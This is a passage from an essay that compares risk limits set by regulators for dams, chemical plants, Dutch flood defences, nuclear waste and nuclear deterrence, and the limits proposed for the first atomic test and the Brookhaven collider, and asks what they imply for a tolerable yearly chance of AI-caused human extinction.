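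Most of ANCOLD's reasons for being lenient towards old dams don't apply to new hazards. If a model hasn't been trained yet, the company can still decide not to train it, and nobody depends on the model. If developers in a managed regime keep introducing stronger models, most of the systems regulators assess will be new, so the stricter limit for new dams is the right one to borrow. A more lenient limit for existing systems would also give companies a reason to release models before the rules took effect.

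Dams that exceed the limit can also stay in use while their owners repair them. Hunter Water, a water company in New South Wales, found in its first risk assessment of Chichester Dam under new state rules that the dam was above the safety threshold in some scenarios (Hunter Water, 2023). In September 2025, the dam was still supplying about 35% of the Lower Hunter region's drinking water (Hunter Water, *Dam Safety Emergency Plan*, 2025).

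In Victoria, DEECA expects the operator of a dam whose risk is above the limit to act quickly, before permanent repairs are ready. Within a year the operator can lower the water level, restrict how the dam is used, watch it more closely or install a warning system. Temporary construction, such as raising the crest of the dam, can follow within two years. A permanent upgrade takes from a few years to about ten, and an operator with many dams should finish all the known work within about 20 years. Once the risk is below the limit, the operator must still reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable.

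Even a temporary exception can account for a lot of the total risk. A dam with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of failure has about a 1% chance of failing within ten years, the same as over a century at 1 in 10,000.

The people downstream run this extra risk in return for a repair engineers know how to make, and a lower water level protects them in the meantime. When AI developers find a specific flaw they know how to fix, they could similarly restrict the model's use until they have fixed it. But engineers know of no such repair for advanced AI as a whole, so a higher limit meant to last until someone finds one could become permanent, like an emergency cap that governments kept renewing.

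## Chemical plants: F-N lines and what they give at eight billion deaths

The sloping part of ANCOLD's limit resembles the F-N lines that regulators use for chemical plants. Each line is a simple formula, so it is easy to calculate the yearly chance it would allow for an accident that killed all eight billion people alive. The results differ enormously, mostly because of where the lines came from and how steeply they fall.

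### Canvey Island

By the 1970s, Canvey Island and the nearby Thames shore had many oil, gas and chemical installations close to homes. *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries* traces the official study of their dangers to a proposal to withdraw planning permission for another refinery. HSE was responsible for the study, but safety specialists at the UK Atomic Energy Authority did most of the work.

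*Respective risks of different energy sources* gives the individual risks estimated in the report, which came out in May 1978. The existing plants gave a person a 530 in a million chance of being killed each year, or about 1 in 1,900. Improvements would cut this to 130 in a million. Adding the proposed plants would raise the risk to 920 in a million without the improvements, or 140 in a million with them.

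Hansard's *Canvey Island and Thurrock* (1979) records the government's response. Albert Booth, the employment secretary, accepted HSE's view that no plant had to close if the operators made the recommended improvements. British Gas was reducing its store of liquefied petroleum gas from over 12,000 tons to about 3,000, and ships in the estuary had to keep to eight knots. HSE advised against further housing developments within about a kilometre of each hazardous installation, but existing houses stayed.

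Booth's statement did not name a tolerable frequency for a major accident. HSE and its advisers later derived one from the risk that remained, reasoning that Parliament had discussed the reports and ministers had judged the improved site just tolerable. In 1991, HSE's advisory committee on dangerous substances used the second Canvey report to set the limit at 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident killing 500 people, according to HSE's nuclear document. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* also cited Canvey but applied the same frequency to 50 deaths, without explaining the change.

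So the British criterion reflects the risk one government tolerated at one site, where closing the plants would have been expensive. By the first report's estimates, the individual risk after the improvements was still slightly above 1 in 10,000, the maximum HSE later set for any member of the public.

HSE described its criterion as directly applicable only to major industrial installations, and warned that it might not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Those accidents kill about as many people as a chemical explosion, so HSE doubted that the criterion would apply to other kinds of accident even at the same scale.

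HSE did not treat the limit as absolute in practice either. O'Donnell, of HSE, reported in *Recent developments in the use of societal risk assessment* (2009) that about 50 of Britain's 1,400 major-hazard sites exceeded it. HSE's since-withdrawn advice for inspectors of such sites, *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, calls the region above the limit "uncomfortably high" but says HSE's policy was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risk. Operators were to take cheap measures voluntarily, and larger reductions could wait until old plant needed replacing. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) notes that the British risk criteria are widely accepted but have no basis in statute.

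### From one point to a line

A limit for 50 deaths doesn't determine the limit for 500. For that, regulators need a line, usually of the form

F = L / N^α

where F is the highest yearly frequency allowed for accidents killing N or more people, L is the frequency allowed for one or more deaths, and α sets how quickly the limit falls as the death toll rises. On a graph with logarithmic scales this is a straight line with slope −α.

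HSE's inspectors assumed a slope of −1, so the line through the 50-death point is F = 0.01/N. An accident that kills ten times as many people then has to be ten times less likely. As Høj points out in *F-N Criterion lines*, frequency multiplied by deaths is the same everywhere on such a line. If a plant can have only one size of accident, the British line allows it 0.01 expected deaths a year, whatever that size is.

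The Dutch criterion for a single installation is F = 0.001/N², with a slope of −2. Accidents that kill ten times as many people must be a hundred times less frequent, so expected deaths must fall as accidents get larger. Risk analysts call such a criterion averse to large accidents.

| People killed | British line (slope −1) | Expected deaths a year | Dutch line (slope −2) | Expected deaths a year |
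|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 1 in a billion | 0.000001 |

At 50 deaths, the Dutch figure is 1 in 2.5 million, 500 times stricter than the British one. But it wasn't a strict limit. According to Omgevingsweb, a Dutch website on planning law, the legal limit under the old rules applied to the risk at a particular place. For the risk to a group, the figure was an "orientation value", and the authorities could approve a plant that exceeded it if they justified their decision.

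The Netherlands has since moved away from the formula. Its Environment and Planning Act replaced the old decrees in January 2024. *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid*, from the Dutch institute for public safety (NIPV), explains that "attention areas" for fire, explosion and toxic clouds replace group risk. The authority decides what protection people inside those areas need. Some authorities still use the old value. For example, Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Overzicht verschillen huidige en toekomstige beleidsregels* shows that the province wrote it into its own policy.

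### Whether large accidents should count extra

A slope of −1 already makes regulators stricter about large accidents. The argument for a steeper slope is that harm can grow faster than the number of deaths. An explosion that kills 1,000 people in a small town may overwhelm the hospitals, close the main employer and leave too few people to keep the town running. The same number of deaths spread across a country would not have these effects. A large accident may also show people that a technology is more dangerous than they had believed.

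HSE looked for evidence that the public sees it this way. One review, as O'Donnell summarises it, found little sign that people object to multiple deaths as such. They react to how dreadful an accident is, whether a company or the government is to blame, and what it suggests about future dangers. A second report found some support for considering scale in the decision as a whole, but the balance of opinion was against building it into the numbers. HSE then told its inspectors to use expected deaths, with no extra weight for large accidents.

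Everything people react to in an accident depends on more than the number of dead. A steeper F-N line penalises a familiar kind of accident as heavily as a dreaded one that kills as many people.

Giving large accidents extra weight also invites what O'Donnell calls "salami slicing". Suppose a planner scores each possible accident as the square of the deaths. A housing estate where 100 people could die then scores 10,000. If the builder splits the estate into ten applications covering ten people each, every application scores 100 and the total is only 1,000, although the same people face the same explosion. An AI company could similarly ask a regulator to assess each use of a model separately, even though one flaw could affect all of them.

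The case for extra weight is much stronger for human extinction. An event that kills everyone leaves nobody to recover and prevents all later generations, which is a further loss however people feel about large accidents. But a straight line on an F-N graph represents this loss poorly. The Dutch slope makes the same adjustment between 100 and 1,000 deaths as between 800 million and eight billion. The world is much the same after 100 deaths as after 1,000, but 800 million deaths would leave more than seven billion survivors and eight billion would leave none.

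### Evans and Verlander's objection

A more basic objection applies to every F-N line, whatever its slope. Evans and Verlander (1997) argued in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that the lines can lead to unreasonable or inconsistent conclusions.

To test a plant, an analyst estimates how often it will have accidents of each size or larger, then divides each frequency by the maximum the line allows for that size. The plant's score is the largest of these ratios. A score of 1 is just tolerable, and anything higher fails.

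The British line can unreasonably fail a plant with a lower expected death toll than one it passes. Suppose the only possible accident at one plant would kill 100 people and has a yearly chance of 1.1 in 10,000. The plant fails because the limit for accidents with at least 100 deaths is 1 in 10,000, although its expected toll is 0.011 deaths a year. At a second plant, suppose accidents with at least N deaths happen exactly as often as the line permits, for every N up to 1,000. This plant passes, with an expected toll of about 0.075 deaths a year, nearly seven times as high.

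*FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) illustrates the inconsistency with two systems judged against the line F = 1/N. On average, one has an accident that kills ten people once every ten years, and the other has an accident that kills 100 people once a century. Both score exactly 1, so each is just tolerable by this criterion. Together they should also be just tolerable against the sum of their limits, 2/N, but their combined score is 0.55 because they reach their limits at different death tolls. An operator could therefore make both kinds of accident 80% more frequent and still pass if the systems were assessed together.

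If the regulator keeps the original limit for the pair, the combined score is 1.1, so two systems that are tolerable separately become intolerable together. A regulator may want that from a cap on total risk, but it then has to decide where one system ends and the next begins. This is hard for AI, since one company may run several models and thousands of other businesses may build products on each.

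Evans and Verlander would drop F-N lines and choose whichever option minimises expected harm. Large accidents can still count extra under this rule, as long as somebody states how much worse they are. The rule is consistent, but it ranks options and doesn't by itself set a maximum acceptable risk. To apply it to AI, a government would first have to put a value on extinction, then compare the expected harm of a managed regime with that of the alternatives.

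### Extending the lines to everyone

At eight billion deaths, the formulas give these limits:

| Rule | Highest yearly chance | Average wait | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANCOLD's flat limit for existing dams | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 years | 80,000 |
| British point, slope −1 | about 1 in 10^12 | 800 billion years | 0.01 |
| ANCOLD's sloping line, continued | about 1 in 10^13 | 8 trillion years | 0.001 |
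| Dutch line, slope −2 | about 1.6 in 10^23 | 6 × 10^22 years | about 10^−13 |

The highest limit is about 640,000 trillion times the lowest. Even the British figure is about nine million times lower than the 1 in 87,000 that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues gave as a probable ceiling on natural extinction risk. The physicist Adrian Kent separately derived a limit on extinction risk in an argument about particle colliders.

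Most of the range comes from differences in slope. The Dutch line and ANCOLD's sloping line both give a limit of 1 in 1,000 a year when extended back to a single death, but at eight billion deaths their limits differ by a factor of eight billion.

Much smaller differences matter too, because the British criterion has to be extended from 50 deaths to a number 160 million times larger. If its slope were −1.2 instead of −1, the limit for eight billion deaths would be 44 times lower, but the limit for 500 deaths would be only 1.6 times lower, a difference nobody could detect in the record of chemical accidents. HSE's unexplained switch from 500 deaths to 50 changes the result by another factor of ten.

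The answer also depends on what AI is compared to. The British line is for one site, so applying it to all the world's AI systems together would allow them the same expected toll as a single chemical works, one death a century. HSE's advisers faced a smaller version of this problem in their 1991 study. They multiplied Canvey's risk per tonne of dangerous substances by the tonnage handled in all of Britain to get a level of national risk that would call for closer scrutiny. HSE reports that they couldn't decide whether that level, or any other, was the most the country should tolerate.

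If AI were allowed as many expected deaths as Britain's 1,400 major-hazard sites together, with each site exactly on the line, the limit would rise from 1 in 800 billion a year to about 1 in 570 million. If the whole world had as many such sites per head as Britain, and AI were allowed as many expected deaths as all of them, the limit would be about 1 in 5 million. All three figures use the British point and a slope of −1, and differ only in how much industry AI is compared with.

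The evidence behind the lines can't settle these choices, because regulators fitted the lines to accidents under conditions that don't hold for human extinction. Those accidents happen in one place and leave most people alive. At Canvey, planners could keep new houses a kilometre away, and emergency services could come from outside. The government promised to keep the site under close review, so it could have changed its mind after a bad accident. It could also judge the plants against others of the same kind.

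### What still holds at that scale

Even when F-N lines are extended to eight billion deaths, a larger catastrophe should have a lower permitted frequency. If every death counts equally, the permitted frequency should fall at least in proportion to the number of deaths. ANCOLD's limit breaks this rule because it stays flat as deaths increase. Under the rule, a catastrophe that killed everyone should be at least 80 times less likely than one that killed 100 million people. This ratio doesn't depend on L, so people who disagree about the absolute limit could still agree on the ratio.

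The requirement to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable also carries over, since it applies below the limit wherever the limit is set. HSE reduced it to asking operators what more they could do and why they haven't done it. Its guidance put the value of preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008, and mentioned a suggestion that operators near the limit might have to spend up to ten times the value of the benefit. Suppose a safeguard cut the yearly chance of human extinction by 1 in a million. It would prevent 8,000 expected deaths a year, worth about £13 billion at that value, and a regulator using the factor of ten could require spending of up to £130 billion a year on it.

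The stopping point for these demands doesn't carry over to AI. HSE's inspectors treated societal risk as broadly acceptable once it fell to a hundredth of the limit, whereas the 1991 study had set the "negligible" level at a thousandth. Neither level can be calculated without a limit for extinction, so AI developers could never claim on this basis that they had done enough.

ALARP also doesn't establish that the remaining risk is low enough to accept. A company may have taken every practicable precaution and still be operating something far too dangerous. HSE can refuse such an activity without estimating how often an accident would happen. It will consider a ban if nobody can find control measures "that one could feel confident would work in practice", or if the public, through democratic processes, remains unconvinced that anyone should run the risk. For example, Britain banned the manufacture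 and use of 2-naphthylamine in 1967, because it is a potent carcinogen that readily turns from a solid into a vapour, which makes exposure very hard to control.

A regulator could refuse an AI system on the same ground without setting an acceptable yearly chance of eight billion deaths. HSE found that such bans were rare, partly because engineers can now control most industrial risks. When the authorities kept the ban on 2-naphthylamine, they also considered that industry had alternatives.

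## Risks carried with no end date: Dutch dikes, nuclear waste and nuclear deterrence

The Dutch can't give up the land behind their dikes as easily as British industry could give up 2-naphthylamine. About two-thirds of the Netherlands is liable to flood, and roughly nine million people live behind its main flood defences. Unlike reactors, the dikes have no closing date. Buried nuclear waste stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years, and no nuclear-armed state has set a date for giving up its arsenal. In each case people expect to carry the risk indefinitely, as they would in a managed regime.

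### Van Dantzig's calculation

On 1 February 1953 a storm surge broke the dikes of the south-western Netherlands in 67 places and killed more than 1,800 people. The government appointed the Delta Commission to prevent another disaster, and mathematicians in Amsterdam worked on how high the dikes should be. Engineers had traditionally built them to withstand the highest flood on record. But tide measurements gave no sign of a limit to how high the sea could rise, so a dike of any height would leave some yearly chance of a flood.

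In *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956), the mathematician David van Dantzig treated the height of a dike as an economic choice. A higher dike costs more to build but reduces the expected loss from floods, and the best height minimizes the sum of the building cost and the expected loss.

At Hook of Holland, on the coast near Rotterdam, every extra quarter of a metre roughly halved the yearly chance that the sea would rise that high. If the sea overtops the present dike with a yearly chance p, raising the dike by X metres cuts the chance to p × e^(−αX), where α measures how quickly higher floods become rarer. Van Dantzig assumed that a flood destroys everything in the area, worth V in total, and that people mend the dike within a year. The expected yearly loss is then V times the chance of a flood. To cover all future losses, the government would have to invest that amount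 divided by the interest rate, i. Raising the dike costs k per metre on top of a fixed starting cost. The total is lowest when one more centimetre would cost exactly as much as it saved, which happens when

yearly chance of a flood = (i × k) / (α × V)

The optimal yearly chance of a flood does not depend on the height of the existing dike, and it halves when the value of what lies behind the dike doubles. With the most cautious values that van Dantzig considered (10 billion guilders of property, 42 million guilders per metre of added height, an α of 2.6 and 2% interest after allowing for economic growth), the formula gives about 1 in 31,000 a year. His fuller version allowed for the slow sinking of the land and doubled the property value to account for lives and other losses without a market price.

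He doubted several of these inputs. He found it hard to see why the safety of later generations should depend on the interest rate at one arbitrary moment. To value lives, he considered using what the state already spent on preventing deaths at railway crossings or in factories. But those amounts varied greatly with how strongly a danger appealed to the public imagination, so he thought their average would be a poor standard. Any value for lives that he considered acceptable would barely raise the dikes, since even doubling V adds only about 27 centimetres. He concluded that the responsible authorities, not scientists, had to choose the factor.

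Van Dantzig could not estimate the loss from the largest floods. If enough land went under water, the country would lack the resources to reclaim it, and he expected the loss to jump sharply at some unknown point, beyond which the nation could not continue to exist. Most of the AI catastrophes considered here would cause losses beyond that point, where his method does not work.

### How 1 in 125,000 became 1 in 10,000

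The Delta Commission applied the method to Central Holland, where a flood would do the most damage. According to the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency's *Dutch dikes, and risk hikes* (2004), the method put the best yearly chance of a flood at 8 in a million, or 1 in 125,000. But the commission advised a standard of 1 in 10,000, because it considered the calculation very uncertain, expected the dikes to be stronger than the standard required, and did not think that a flood would destroy everything.

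The Dutch standard required dikes to withstand a water level with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being reached each year. At Hook of Holland this was about five metres, roughly how high the sea could have risen in 1953 if every contributing factor had peaked at once. Because dikes had to withstand that level, the actual yearly chance of a flood was lower, possibly close to 1 in 100,000.

Van Dantzig's formula was also wrong for a growing economy. In *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas* (2006), the economist Carel Eijgenraam called the solution "both incomplete and wrong" because it returns the dike to the same flood probability after every investment. In *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* (2009), he argued that the key measure is the expected yearly loss, which under some conditions should stay within a constant range. The chance of a flood must therefore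 fall as the potential damage grows. The standards had not changed in 40 years, although the Environmental Assessment Agency estimated that the value behind the dikes had grown sixfold.

Under Eijgenraam's correction, if the yearly chance of a flood starts at 1 in 10,000 and falls by 1.9% a year, the growth rate in later Dutch calculations, the chance of even one flood over all future time is only about 0.5%. With a constant yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, a flood is practically certain sooner or later. The 0.5% figure holds only if both the economy and the defences keep improving for ever, which is a lot to assume. Even so, an ordinary cost-benefit argument can favour a falling limit over a constant one without any special concern for the distant future.

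### The standards since 2017

Dutch law now limits the chance of the flood itself. The Expertise Network for Flood Protection's *Fundamentals of Flood Protection* (2016) explains how the government derived the limits, which took effect in January 2017. Nobody behind the main defences should have more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in a flood each year. Planners convert this into a limit on flooding by estimating how many people would die and how many could leave in time. In a large, deep polder (land below water level, enclosed by dikes), a flood kills about 1% of the people who stay, so if nobody can leave, the limit is 1 in 1,000 a year. In a small, deep polder that fills quickly, about 10% would die, so the limit is 1 in 10,000.

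This individual limit determines the standard for about a third of the country's 234 stretches of flood defence. For the others, a cost-benefit calculation that counts each death as a loss of €6.7 million gives a stricter result. The government also considered the chance of very large death tolls, and took it into account in the standards for six stretches in the south-west. The highest permitted yearly chance of flooding ranges from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million.

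If every defence met its standard, the yearly chance of a flood that killed 10,000 people would be about 1 in 100,000. The old Dutch guideline for a single chemical plant, extended to the same death toll, allows 1 in 100 billion, a million times less. Part of the gap arises because the flood figure covers the whole country. Another part may arise, as HSE's reasoning would suggest, because the Dutch can refuse a chemical plant but can't opt out of the risk of flooding from the sea.

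Dutch law applies these limits to each year separately, so several safe years can't make up for a dangerous one. A yearly limit on AI risk would need the same rule, or companies could justify a reckless year by promising caution later.

### Keeping the standard

Van Dantzig estimated that neglected dikes lose about 70 centimetres of height per century relative to the sea, which would make a flood about seven times as likely.

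The law sets two figures for each stretch of dike, a maximum chance of flooding and a stricter "alert value". Once the estimated chance exceeds the alert value, the authority in charge has to inform the minister and can seek a subsidy for reinforcement. This should leave enough time to do the work before the chance exceeds the maximum. The authorities assess each defence every twelve years, and the government reviews the standards on the same cycle. Between assessments, the authorities inspect the dikes, repair damaged grass and control muskrats. Regional water authorities pay for maintenance out of their own taxes. For a subsidised reinforcement, central government pays half, the water authorities together pay 40%, and the one responsible for the dike pays the remaining 10%.

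Even so, most of the main defences don't yet meet the 2017 standards, which have a 2050 deadline, according to the Dutch Delta Programme. About 2,000 kilometres of dike may need work, and the authorities have upgraded or declared safe 219 kilometres so far. About 80% of the people behind the defences had the promised individual protection in 2020, and the programme expects only 82% to have it by 2029.

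Compliance was already a problem in 2004, when the Environmental Assessment Agency found that only about half of the defences met the older standards. About 15% certainly did not, and nobody had enough information to judge the rest. The government had repeatedly postponed the deadline. The Delta Programme now expects to have €27.4 billion until 2050 but needs €30.8 billion. DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026) reports that the government's own commissioner has called for raising spending on flood defences, fresh water and climate adaptation from about 1% of GDP to at least 2%.

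The Netherlands is rich, has had specialised water authorities since the Middle Ages, and has many people living below sea level. If even it falls decades behind its own standard, a new AI regulator could easily do the same. The Environmental Assessment Agency also observed that political interest declines rapidly after a disaster. An AI regime would have to maintain that interest without any disaster to remember, and possibly against opposition from companies that profit from looser controls. The actual risk would therefore probably exceed the legal limit.

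### Waste that has to stay safe unattended

Regulators of nuclear waste assume that sooner or later nobody will be looking after it. In Britain, the Environment Agency and Northern Ireland Environment Agency's *Geological Disposal Facilities on Land for Solid Radioactive Wastes* (2009) has a guidance level of 1 in a million a year for the people at greatest risk, which applies after the operator's authorisation has ended. This is the same as HSE's figure for a broadly acceptable risk. It is only a guidance level, since nobody can check a prediction about the distant future by measurement. (Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, drew on radiation policy for his much lower limit on global catastrophes.)

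The agencies are updating this guidance, which is around 15 years old according to their consultation draft *Disposal facilities for solid radioactive waste*. *Consultation on Near-surface Disposal Facilities on Land for Solid Radioactive Wastes* (2025), the draft from the Scottish regulator SEPA, counts all the disposals at one permitted site together. An operator therefore can't meet the standard by splitting the waste into small batches, the way O'Donnell's housing developer could with planning applications.

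*ICRP Publication 122* (Weiss, Larsson and colleagues, 2013) applies the International Commission on Radiological Protection's principle that future people should have "at least the same level of protection as the current generation". American regulators struggled to apply this principle at Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste repository in Nevada. The Environmental Protection Agency first limited the yearly dose to the most exposed people to 15 millirem (0.15 millisieverts) for 10,000 years. In 2004 a federal appeals court rejected the cut-off because the National Academy of Sciences had advised the agency to cover the time of greatest risk, which could come hundreds of thousands of years later. In 2008 the agency added a yearly limit of 100 millirem from 10,000 to one million years.

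At the usual estimate of a 5% chance of fatal cancer per sievert, these limits for the repository, which has never opened, correspond to yearly risks of about 1 in 130,000 and 1 in 20,000. The later limit allows nearly seven times as much risk, partly because calculations over such long periods are so uncertain. That is hard to reconcile with equal protection for future people, although the later limit matches today's international limit on the public's exposure from all regulated sources.

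The International Commission plans for the loss of institutional control by distinguishing three periods: one when people directly supervise the site, one after closure when some records and restrictions remain, and one when everyone has forgotten the site. The repository must still contain the waste in the third period. Under the general American rule for such repositories, operators cannot count on guards, fences or maintenance beyond 100 years after disposal. At Yucca Mountain, the government also had to calculate the radiation dose if someone drilling for water unknowingly bored through a waste container.

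A constant yearly risk limit works for nuclear waste, as it does for a power station, because only the few people living nearby face the highest risk. An AI system with a 1 in a million yearly chance of causing human extinction would have a 63% chance of causing it within the million years that the Yucca Mountain standard covers. It would still satisfy the principle of equal protection, because people alive in any future year would face the same risk as people today, and the principle excludes people who would never be born.

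### The yearly chance of nuclear war

Nuclear deterrence has no regulator, and no authority has ever set a limit on the yearly chance that it fails. But several researchers have estimated that chance.

*Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), by the Stanford cryptographer Martin Hellman, estimates the yearly chance of a full-scale war that grows out of a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Hellman counted three events in 50 years that could have started such a crisis, and gave each a one in three chance of doing so. He put the chance that a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at between 10% and 50%, and used the same range for the chance that this leads to full-scale war. Multiplying these figures gives between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 200 per year. The event count has some basis in history, but the last two probabilities are judgements, and they account for the whole width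 of the range.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) estimated the yearly chance that American or Russian leaders would mistake a false alarm for an attack and start a nuclear war. They built a fault tree, which reactor engineers use to combine the probabilities of separate failures, and drew on public information about false alarms and near misses. Their 90% range was about 1 in 5,000 to 7 in 100.

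The Forecasting Research Institute (2024) asked experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster said 1%.

| Estimate | Event | Yearly chance | Over 100 years, if constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman | Full-scale war after a Cuba-type crisis | 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 200 | 2% to 39% |
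| Barrett, Baum and Hostetler | US–Russian war after a false alarm | 1 in 5,000 to 7 in 100 | 2% to over 99% |
| Median expert | More than 10 million deaths | about 1 in 400 | 22% |
| Median superforecaster | More than 10 million deaths | about 1 in 2,100 | 5% |

The rows aren't directly comparable because they describe different events, none of which is human extinction. History doesn't narrow the range much. The 77 years without nuclear war since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 rule out, at the 95% confidence level, only yearly chances above about 1 in 26.

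All of these estimates are high compared with the risks regulators allow elsewhere. HSE aimed for no more than a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of a major industrial accident. The median expert's estimate for at least 10 million nuclear deaths is about twelve times that.

### Whether living with a risk means accepting it

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr proposed using historical accident statistics to infer what risks people accept, an approach known as "revealed preference". He assumed that societies find a reasonable balance between a technology's risks and benefits by trial and error. Starr concluded from such data that people accept risks about 1,000 times higher when they choose them, as skiers do, than when others impose them. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) recounts that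 he later recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per person per year, which he equated with the risks people normally accept in everyday life.

If revealed preference were a sound guide to acceptable risk, nuclear deterrence would be a strong precedent for AI. Billions of people have lived with it for decades, and most governments that have nuclear weapons have kept them. An AI company could argue that the world already accepts a 1 in 400 yearly chance of at least 10 million deaths, so a managed AI regime with the same risk should be acceptable too.

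Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978) objected that people may put up with a risk because they don't know about it or have no better option. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* they asked people directly about 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, handguns and skiing. The participants thought many of the existing risks were too high.

This objection is especially strong for deterrence. Governments kept many false alarms secret, so the public couldn't have known the risk. No one can move out of range of a nuclear war's effects, and a country that gives up its own weapons remains exposed to other countries' weapons. Governments also did not endorse deterrence as permanent. The nuclear powers that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 promised to pursue negotiations on disarmament. At most, leaders' behaviour shows that they preferred deterrence to the alternatives they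 thought they had, such as disarming while a rival did not.

Starr's results also count against using deterrence as a precedent. Most people never chose the risk of nuclear war, so by his reasoning it should be far below the risks people take voluntarily. If it isn't, either his pattern doesn't hold or the risk doesn't reflect what people want. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, Starr also thought technologists in a democracy should measure risks but not decide whether to accept them.

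The Dutch flood limits are better evidence of what a society accepts, because parliament debated them, the law states them and taxpayers know they pay for the dikes. But even there, relying on revealed preference would lead to the strange conclusion that the Dutch accept a higher risk than their own law allows, because they have taken so long to meet the standards.

### Which of the three AI resembles

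After a flood, people can pump out the water, rebuild the dike and raise it. Van Dantzig's formula depends on this recovery because it adds up the expected losses from successive floods. The 1953 flood also gave the Netherlands the evidence and political will to build better defences. A managed AI regime could similarly learn from precursors and from accidents that society survives, but not from human extinction.

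Of the three risks, nuclear waste is the least similar to AI, because a sealed repository needs no staff and its contents become less dangerous as they decay. An AI system has to be monitored for as long as it runs, and developers will probably replace it with a more capable one.

Of the three risks, nuclear deterrence is the most like AI. Its failure could destroy organised society, several rival governments control the danger, and safety depends on people and machines making the right decision every time. Deterrence might be easier to manage than AI, because warheads are hard to make and states can count them, whereas anyone who steals an AI model can copy it.

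The Dutch institutions are the ones to copy, though: a published limit, an alert value that triggers work early, dedicated taxes and regular reassessment. They would have to work much faster for AI. A dike weakens over decades, so an inspection every twelve years can catch the problem in time, but AI developers release new models every few months.

Waste regulators assume that control will lapse, and the same assumption would be a useful test for AI. Suppose that war, corruption or political collapse disabled the controls on AI once in 500 years on average, and that each lapse had a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. That alone would add a risk of 1 in 5,000 a year, however well the controls worked the rest of the time. To reduce this part of the risk to 1 in a million a year, with the same 10% chance per lapse, the controls could lapse only once in 100,000 years on average, which is more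 than ten times as long as any human institution has lasted.

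## The first atomic test and particle colliders: limits proposed for risks to everyone

A leader of the project that built the atomic bomb reportedly set a limit on the chance that the first test would destroy the world, though nobody has set a limit on the yearly chance of nuclear war. Scientists considered a similar risk in 1999, shortly before a new particle collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. In both cases they discussed how small a chance of killing everyone would be acceptable, a question that regulators of reactors, dams and chemical plants never had to consider.

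### Compton's three in a million

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion could make the nitrogen in the air fuse. Fusion would release more heat, which would fuse more nitrogen, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be head of the Los Alamos laboratory, reported the concern to his superior, Arthur Compton.

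The limit comes from a 1959 magazine article in which the writer Pearl Buck recalled a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage. According to it, Compton would not proceed if the calculated chance of vaporising the earth was more than about three in a million, and the result was slightly lower. Some later accounts mistakenly give the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller, including Horgan (2015), in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, and a news report quoted in *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025).

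Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, thought the figure was nonsense. He told Horgan in 1991 that he had checked Teller's idea straight away and found it "just incredibly unlikely". Emil Konopinski and colleagues later showed in detail that heated air would always lose energy to radiation faster than fusion could supply it. In 1976 Bethe wrote that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". The physicist Adrian Kent asked him about the figure through an intermediary in 2000, and Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

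Bethe was talking about how large the risk was, not how large a risk Compton would have accepted. Kent found no risk estimate in the Los Alamos analysis, nor anything from which Compton could have calculated one. But Compton lived for three years after the article appeared and, as far as Kent knew, never corrected it. Kent therefore inferred that Compton did make the statement and regarded three in a million as roughly the limit of acceptable risk. Bethe, however, believed that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Buck also quoted Compton as preferring Nazi slavery to any chance of "drawing the final curtain on mankind", which, taken literally, would allow no risk at all.

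Even if the limit is genuine, it is a poor precedent for a permanent risk. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* puts the expected toll of a three-in-a-million chance at about 7,000 deaths. Compton would have been accepting that risk once, during a war against Nazi Germany, although Germany surrendered ten weeks before the test. If the same risk were accepted every year, the catastrophe would happen after about 333,000 years on average. The public also had no say, because the project was secret.

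### The Brookhaven collider

Brookhaven's Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider smashes gold nuclei together at very high energies. In July 1999 the physicist Frank Wilczek replied in *Scientific American* to a reader who feared that it might create black holes. He also mentioned that collisions might produce strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing strange quarks as well as the kinds found in ordinary nuclei. He said that a strangelet disaster was not plausible, but according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), questions about the collider's safety spread through the media.

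A strangelet would be dangerous only if it had a negative charge and lasted long enough to come to rest. It would then attract and absorb an ordinary nucleus, and it might keep growing until it had consumed the planet.

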